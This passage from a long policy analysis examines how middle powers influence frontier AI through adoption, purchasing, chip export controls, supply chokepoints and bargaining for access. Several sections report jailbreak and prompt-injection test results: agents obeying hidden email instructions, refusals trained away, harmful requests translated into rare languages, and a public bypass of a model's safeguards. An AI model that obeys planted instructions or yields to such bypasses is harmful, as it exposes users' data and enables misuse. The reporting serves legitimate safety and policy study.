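| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

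By these figures, the United States has about 72 million users, or 7 percent of the world total. The Global South has a much lower adoption rate than the North but far more people, so about two-thirds of all users live there.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates AI use. The company starts with Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data and finds what fraction of them visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. It multiplies this by an estimate of how many people have a computer, then scales the result up for phones, assuming that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split their other browsing.

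Many Europeans refuse to share diagnostic data. Where the sharing rate is below average, Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the world average. For example, if 40 percent of the observed users in a country use AI, the world average is 15 percent, and people there share data half as often as the average, Microsoft would use 27.5 percent. This method probably understates use in some privacy-minded countries where AI is popular.

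Data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and Microsoft gives Ethiopia, Uganda and several of their neighbours a single regional figure. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft's estimates also leave out AI built into other software. A bank clerk whose software calls a frontier model in the background isn't counted as a user, although the bank may be paying for AI and people with free chatbots are not.

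Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, not how many people use AI. It reports that Americans accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude use in 2025. That is about three times their share of AI users in Microsoft's figures. India came second in November 2025, with 5.8 percent. Anthropic also divides each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026) reports that India scored 0.28 on this index and ranked 98th of 116 countries. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia now ranks first, with a score above six.

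These figures cover only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* covers several chatbots, using website traffic figures from the data company Similarweb, but these measure visits more accurately than the number of users.

Language affects how quickly AI use spreads. Fan and Nguyen (2026) studied five rounds of Anthropic's data in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund. They found that AI spreads across occupations more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. Microsoft links recent growth in AI use in Japan and South Korea to models that handle Japanese and Korean better.

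### What foreign customers are worth to developers

Usage data allows a rough estimate of how much of a frontier developer's revenue comes from abroad. About 78 percent of Claude use in 2025 was outside the United States, but foreign users probably pay less on average. If each unit of use abroad brings in a quarter as much revenue as in the United States, foreign customers supply 48 percent of the total. Their share is 27 percent if it brings in a tenth as much, and 64 percent if it brings in half as much.

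Larger technology companies are near the middle of that range. Alphabet earned about 51 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and Microsoft about 49 percent in its 2025 financial year. A reasonable guess is therefore that OpenAI and Anthropic earn 40 to 60 percent of their revenue abroad. The share could be lower if American businesses spend unusually heavily on AI, since the figures for Claude's own apps exclude companies that build Claude into their products.

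The EU's share is smaller. Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, 15 percent of it from the EU, which is within Siegmann and Anderljung's range for the EU's share of AI spending. A complete EU boycott would cost the developer $1.5 billion in revenue a year, five times the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover.

The developer would lose less than that in profit, because it would no longer pay to serve those customers. If serving them costs $600 million, the boycott reduces its profit by $900 million. If the developer is short of computing power, it can sell some of the freed capacity to other customers. Selling two-thirds of that capacity at the same price would recover $600 million and leave a loss of $300 million, the same as the maximum fine. A boycott is therefore a much weaker threat when developers have customers waiting.

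It would also hurt the buyers. European companies would have to use weaker models while their American competitors kept the best ones, and many would probably ask for exemptions within weeks.

Governments could more easily sustain a joint purchasing standard, under which they would buy only from developers that, for example, let outsiders test their models and protect the weights against theft. But public purchasing is only about 14 percent of the EU's economy. If governments account for a similar share of AI spending, the standard would put about $210 million of the invented developer's revenue at stake. That could be enough to make the developer pay for an outside test, but probably not to make it redesign how it trains its models. The standard would have more effect if banks and hospitals also adopted it, or if other countries joined. Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea would be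 useful partners, since Anthropic (2026) lists them among the five countries that use Claude most.

### When buyers have changed a product

The clearest case of a buyer changing a frontier model comes from the United States. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for American national security agencies in response to their requests. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. The change loosened a restriction, but in a separate version of the model.

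The US government has also tried to set conditions for models in general. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months. The order may have encouraged the tests, but both companies had worked on political bias before it.

Even a very large buyer can fail to change an AI developer's terms of use. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use of its models. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, although this put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. A middle power's defence ministry would have far less to offer or withhold.

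Foreign customers have won changes that are easier to make. Since February 2025, OpenAI has let some business customers store their data in Europe, which helps them meet local requirements but doesn't change the model.

In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, a voluntary standard for saving electricity. Manufacturers soon met it across most of their ranges, because a sleep mode cost little to add and making a separate government model would have been a nuisance. An AI purchasing standard is most likely to spread beyond government in the same way if it requires something a developer can do once for every customer, such as protecting the weights or testing a model before release.

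### Who chooses Chinese and open-weight models

Customers who dislike an American developer's terms can now choose a Chinese model. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's share of chatbot use at about 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It also estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and American services are restricted or unavailable in some of these countries.

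These figures leave out people who run the models themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers' models made up about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' models. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times. OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many models, found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of its traffic over a similar period, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks.

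Governments use Chinese models too. AI Singapore, a national research programme, had built its models for Southeast Asian languages on American models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore is a close partner of the United States, so the choice suggests that quality and price can matter more than geopolitical alignment.

In June 2026 the US government gave foreign buyers another reason to look for alternatives to American models when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign citizens from its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic took both offline. According to Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that relying too heavily on American models was risky, and France announced another €655 million for AI. An order like this cannot cut off a foreign buyer, such as a hospital in Lyon, from an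 open-weight model it already has on its own machines.

### How safe those models are

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents running on it were about 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on, such as an instruction in an email to send the user's passwords to a stranger.

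CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants to promote American AI, and Chinese developers have since released several newer models. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten requests for working attacks, which suggests the problem still existed in mid-2026.

A careful developer can't fully prevent misuse of a model whose weights are public, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In 2023 Gade and colleagues did this to a model from Meta for less than $200. Hidden instructions are a different problem, since the people who deploy an agent want it to resist them. A ministry in Nairobi that chooses a more resistant model, or adds its own filters, makes itself safer even if criminals can use the original model.

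### Whether foreign demand speeds up Chinese developers

Downloads bring a developer no money directly, but foreign customers do pay for Chinese apps and for access to models on Chinese companies' servers. MiniMax, for example, had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, roughly 73 percent of it from outside mainland China, and spent about $180 million on research. Foreign customers paid for at most about a fifth of that research, even if serving them had cost nothing, and investors had to cover most of the rest.

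Revenue has probably grown since. Popularity abroad also attracts investors and staff, and outside programmers find faults and write software that works with the model. But serving foreign customers uses scarce chips that Chinese developers need for training. Foreign demand probably speeds these developers up a little, though much less than better access to chips would.

Follower countries that buy from American developers support the leader in the AI race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider lead lets the leader take more precautions, so French or Indian spending on American models could make the leader safer. It could also just make the leader faster. A single country's purchases are too small to determine which effect is larger.

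### Poor defences and what reduces the harm

Most chatbot use adds little to catastrophic risk. Practical advice makes up 28.1 percent of ChatGPT requests and writing 21 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The risk depends more on how much people let AI do without checking it. Anthropic (2026) found that producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of discussion in a chat but a single human instruction in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. A country with few users could therefore be more exposed than one with many if those few have connected agents to the power grid.

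The WannaCry computer attack of May 2017 shows how much preparation matters. The worm spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, using an attack method leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The worm disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, and the UK's National Audit Office concluded that basic security measures could have prevented the disruption. The trusts could have installed the patch even though they had no influence over the agency that developed the attack method.

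Weak defences also endanger people in other countries. In 2016 criminals took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers that still had factory passwords and used them to disrupt major American websites. About 40 percent of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. An AI agent that escaped its developer's control could exploit poorly defended computers in the same way, and so could a criminal using an AI agent. Better security in a middle power would therefore protect other countries too, which slightly weakens the contrast between Leicht's case for resilience at home and attempts to reduce global risk.

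Defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so a country with few security staff gets less protection from the same discovery.

Governments can guard against biological attacks by requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could evade the screening software these companies use. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. A country with DNA manufacturers can make these checks compulsory without requiring anything of AI developers.

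Some exposure comes from the models themselves. In 2023 Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests 79 percent of the time by translating them into less common languages, such as Zulu. Newer models handle more languages, but a government that tests a model only in English may still miss faults that its citizens will encounter. Middle powers are well placed to run tests in other languages.

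### Wars outside the great powers

War could make it harder to use AI carefully. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) that researchers have focused too much on war between great powers. They consider every other kind of conflict, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. Their null hypothesis is that these conflicts matter much less as a source of catastrophic risk as AI becomes more capable. The alternative is that their importance is within a factor of ten of great-power war's.

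They divide the question into three hypotheses:

| More of these conflicts would raise | Through | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The likelihood of great-power war | Great powers backing opposite sides, damaged trust and alliances, and tests of AI weapons that speed up an arms race | Likely, but the increase could be small |
| The expected harm from catastrophic terrorism | Skills learned in war zones, and AI that helps plan attacks or coordinate groups | Likely, with great uncertainty about biological attacks |
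| The expected harm from losing control of AI | Hasty deployment, AI that takes over work from missing officials, and faults that are hard to notice in wartime | Possible, but the most speculative |

For the first two hypotheses, Kempkey and colleagues break each risk into factors that multiply together. They use historical cases and published research to judge whether more conflict would raise or lower each factor. They express their confidence in these judgments in the terms that British intelligence analysts use. They consider the third hypothesis too speculative to analyze this way.

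An invented example shows how their model of escalation works. Suppose there are 50 smaller conflicts, great powers back opposite sides in 40 percent of them, and 20 percent of those reach a dangerous crisis, which makes four crises. If diplomacy resolves 99 percent of such crises, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.04. If AI-generated disinformation and faster weapons cut that success rate to 95 percent, the expected number is 0.2, five times as high. A small drop in diplomacy's success rate can therefore raise the risk of war more than a large rise in the number of conflicts.

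The Cold War is evidence against the first hypothesis, because its dozens of proxy conflicts never led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that crisis management barely contained the danger, and cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. These false alarms show that nuclear war could have started by accident, but proxy conflicts didn't cause most of them, so they are weak evidence about whether proxy conflicts lead to direct war.

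The evidence on terrorism is more direct but doesn't yet involve much AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, and could bring that human skill home.

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the evidence poorly supports the null hypothesis for great-power war and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more research. They judge only the direction of each effect and don't estimate the risk of great-power war, so they can't show that the risks from smaller wars and great-power war are within a factor of ten of each other. Their paper is a good reason to study smaller wars, but it only weakly supports moving money or staff away from preventing large ones.

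All their pathways also require smaller states or armed groups to obtain highly capable AI. Open-weight models make that much easier, and an armed group needs only one copy, so national adoption rates are a poor measure of this danger. Governments in conflict zones can still reduce it by ensuring a person can stop any military AI system, and by keeping direct lines to their opponents for when one fires at the wrong target.

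## Where computing and supply sit, and who can cut off whom

The United States and China have most of the data centres that train and run AI, though people use it almost everywhere. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 and China more than 24. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14. These figures include ordinary data centres, so they understate the American lead in AI. Rules have moved some AI activity between these regions, and American rules caused most of that movement.

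### Chinese developers on rented chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the aims of the controls as strategic and military. The controls applied to shipments of goods, so a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. The Chinese business magazine Caijing explains in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) that renting was mostly legal, except for companies on American blacklists, companies that hid behind shell firms, and anyone who smuggled the chips into China.

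People in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese companies now "train abroad, infer at home", meaning that they train models on foreign chips and answer users' requests on weaker chips in China. In July 2026 the US president's science adviser accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of training models on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Nobody knows exactly how much computing power China rents abroad, because data centres rarely name their tenants. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips supply 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of that rental demand is in Southeast Asia. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips.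 If both the 23 percent and one million figures are right, China's total computing power is equivalent to about 4.3 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total of about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. At 2.8 million, the rented share would be about a third.

Chinese demand explains only part of the data-centre building boom in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, a share that would rise to 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. Johor has cheaper land than Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019.

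Some chips went to China itself. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

### The American rule of November 2026

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to treat remote access to chips as an export. The bill would let the government require cloud companies to check who their customers are (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by August.

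The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, then acted under existing law. Its rule of 19 November controls the export of chips instead of remote access to them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to BIS (2026), the purpose is to stop companies from using third countries to get around the existing controls.

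*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites. The rule applies worldwide, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

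A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. By late November, Nvidia had told its partners it was suspending server shipments to the four Asian countries, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Lenders had also delayed loans to a company with many Chinese customers at its Malaysian data centre.

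The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its rented Nvidia chips. Parrack's estimate of how computing power affects research speed implies that a developer would have to lose about three-quarters of its computing power to work half as fast. If that relationship holds for Moonshot, the company must do most of its training on foreign chips. An industry source told Yicai Global that Chinese companies will build data centres with domestic chips next year, even if this is slower and less profitable, because none dares to fall behind.

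Moonshot also sought remote access to chips in Europe shortly before the rule took effect, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that it mainly wanted capacity for running models but also asked about training. The AI Act evidently did not deter Moonshot, which had little reason to worry about it because the Act's duties depend on where a company sells a model. American rules had made Europe more attractive despite its strict AI laws.

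This activity moved because the leading country restricted a follower, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a middle power adopted a safety rule. It does show that training can move across borders within a few years given a strong enough reason. The move also gave host countries power that middle powers seldom have. If the accusation against Moonshot is correct, Thailand had a near-frontier training run on its territory and could have required safety tests as a condition of operating there. There is no public record of any Southeast Asian government doing so. Malaysia has required permits for re-exports of American AI chips since July 2025, but those permits help enforce American trade controls.

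### Have European rules moved anyone?

The evidence that European rules have moved AI companies is much thinner. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the AI Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16 percent said they were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad. The survey took place two years before the Act entered into force, and it counted quitting and moving together, so it can't show how many companies left.

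A few companies have moved and blamed regulation. In February 2025 the Dutch communications company Bird said it would move most of its operations to New York, Singapore and Dubai, citing European AI rules and difficulty hiring skilled staff. Bird uses AI in its products but doesn't train frontier models, so its departure had no obvious effect on catastrophic risk.

Money and staff were already concentrated in the United States before the Act applied to anyone. Private AI investment in 2023 was about $67 billion in the United States and less than $2 billion in France, according to Stanford HAI's 2024 index. The writer Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that researchers move to the United States for higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. Researchers who leave Paris for those reasons would probably still leave if the EU repealed the Act.

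Energy and permits affect where developers build. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. American projects move faster than most, but crowded power grids, permit rules and local opposition are slowing them. Gulf states, meanwhile, are offering energy and capital. In 2025, OpenAI announced a data centre in northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap, even though Norway is adopting the AI Act.

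A rough comparison with the United Kingdom suggests that the AI Act is not the main reason the EU has attracted few large training runs. The UK is outside the Act and has skilled researchers, but it hasn't attracted many either. It also has expensive electricity and its own copyright and data protection laws, which could also deter developers, so the comparison can't rule out a smaller effect of the Act.

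Copyright law gives developers a clearer reason to train elsewhere. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency sued the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion for copying its pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an illegal copy that Stability had imported into Britain. The High Court rejected that argument in November 2025 because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty did win a small part of its trademark claim.

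The judgment suggests that a company can train a model abroad without following British copyright law and still sell it in Britain. But it doesn't show that Stability trained abroad for that reason. Stability rented Amazon's chips in the United States, where large clusters were easier to find.

Other courts may be less lenient. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics and therefore infringed copyright in Germany, wherever the training had taken place. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, companies' copyright policies should likewise follow EU law wherever they train, so that developers don't gain an advantage by training in a country with weaker rules. Copyright law isn't a safety rule, so even if it does lead developers to train a model in Virginia instead of London, the move alone doesn't make the model more dangerous.

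### Who holds which part of the supply

Some middle powers produce things that frontier developers can't easily replace. The table gives the main ones.

| Supply | Main holders | What a cut-off would stop | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | New production lines for advanced chips | Existing machines keep working, and ASML needs American parts |
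| Chip fabrication | TSMC, in Taiwan | Most new AI chips | Taiwan relies on American military support |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for printing circuits | Several Japanese companies | Chip production, once stocks run out | Customers can develop other suppliers over several years |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea | Many new AI chips | The American company Micron makes it too |
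| Data centres with cheap energy and state funding | The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Computing at those sites | Developers can build elsewhere |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to a single component, foreign memory chips.

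The Dutch restriction on lithography machines is the best example of how a supplier country can affect AI developers:

1. **The Netherlands withholds the best machine.** SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had ordered an EUV machine from ASML. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the export licence expire.
2. **The allies extend the ban.** In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted some less advanced equipment. The United States updated its own controls to match that October, as The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls* describes.
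3. **SMIC finds a slower method.** It printed fine circuits by exposing each layer several times on older machines. In September 2023 a Huawei phone appeared with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip, well beyond the 14-nanometre level that the controls were meant to enforce, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.
4. **Good chips remain scarce.** SMIC has limited capacity, and AI chip designers compete for it with phone and car companies. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese AI chips perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.
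5. **Developers adapt.** They rent chips abroad and build leaner models.

The restriction worked, but it took years to affect developers, and SMIC partly overcame it. A country could not stop a dangerous training run next month by refusing to sell a lithography machine. Cutting off finished chips or memory would affect developers sooner, although they could still use the chips they already had.

The Dutch government acted for military and economic security reasons and under American pressure. Washington also rewarded its allies in December 2024 by exempting countries such as Japan and the Netherlands from some controls if they adopted similar ones, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

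Supplier countries sometimes act alone. In 2019 Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, and South Korean companies responded by developing other sources. China has used its control of rare earths, metals used in many electronic components, as leverage in trade talks with the United States. Garcia Herrero notes that the future of the November chip rule may depend on those talks, because the two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.

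No government is publicly known to have made the supply of chips, memory or machines conditional on a developer's safety practices. A government could try this by adapting the American rule on data centres. For example, South Korea could require a licence for memory that its companies know will go into a frontier developer's chips, and grant the licence only if outsiders had tested the developer's models. The threat of refusal would directly affect OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also put SK Hynix's most profitable sales at risk, and the United States, which South Korea depends on for military protection, could retaliate.

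### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Mythos 5 model with safeguards to stop customers from using its strongest hacking abilities. The next day, someone on X published a way around those safeguards.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or any foreign citizen inside it. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said that another company had reported bypassing Mythos's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The government wanted the models locked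 down until it had strengthened its own computer security.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* explains that customers shared one cloud service, so separating them by nationality was impractical. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and software could pass requests to the models for foreign users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

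Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could produce similar results (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Some commentators suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

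The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

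Canada and France treated the order as a reason to rely less on American models. Neither is known to have threatened to withhold anything the United States needed. The US government and Anthropic negotiated the end of the order.

The order also affected other developers. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can no longer treat such requests as voluntary. The think tank often criticizes President Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that the government acted in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

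Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted four weeks and affected only Italy, whereas a single letter to Anthropic from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sent partly for safety reasons, removed two frontier models from every country within hours. The comparison shows how much more power the developer's home government has, even though the letter's demand for nationality checks was a poor way to fix a fault in a model's safeguards. In November, BIS formally abolished an earlier, unenforced control on the weights of some AI models, but the letter had already shown that the agency could restrict a named model without a general rule.

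### Bargaining for access

Forethought proposes that middle powers insist on equal access to American models to protect themselves from such orders. It argues that the United States needs allies in its competition with China and should have to give them something in return for their support. Middle powers would supply chips, diplomatic backing and military help, and both their companies and their armed forces would get frontier models.

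Middle powers could give the United States more to lose by refusing if they bought shares in American developers, hosted secure data centres for them and used their models widely. They would also need an alternative if the United States still refused. Forethought thinks the only credible one is China, to which they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment. It acknowledges that this threat is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable. At a much later stage, middle powers might demand the ability to disable American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

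The June order exposes a weakness in the first part of this plan. Anthropic already wanted to sell to foreigners, so making their business more valuable to Anthropic would not have kept the models available. A data centre in Britain would not have helped either, because the order covered every location outside the United States. Middle powers would need leverage over the American government, such as control over the supply of memory or chipmaking machines.

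The China option could also make AI more dangerous by bringing Chinese developers closer to the leader. Forethought itself lists fiercer competition and a higher risk of war among the possible downsides of stronger middle powers. But it also thinks these powers might press Washington and Beijing to slow down.

Tran argues that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India gain by delaying commitments and staying connected to both sides, because an early choice could lock them into one country's technology. But a country that never commits may have less to offer in return for guaranteed access.

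A more basic objection is that bargaining for access could weaken a country's regulators. If Britain's hospitals and armed forces relied on an American model under such an agreement, a British regulator that found the model unsafe would have to consider whether a fine or ban would endanger the agreement. Ministers might tell it to wait. Chatham House warns that dependence on the leading countries for models and computing power will limit middle powers' ambitions, though it thinks they can still choose where to depend on others.

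American strategists also see access as a source of influence. In July 2025, the Washington security think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to help other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own. A country that accepted would save money but have less computing of its own to rely on in a dispute.

A country that depends on foreign suppliers can still regulate them if its supply agreement protects the regulator's powers. A middle power could ask for the contract that guarantees supply to include the right to test every model it receives and early notice of serious accidents. The American government would find those terms easier to accept than a promise never to restrict exports, and a developer that already shares its models with outside testers would lose little by agreeing to them.
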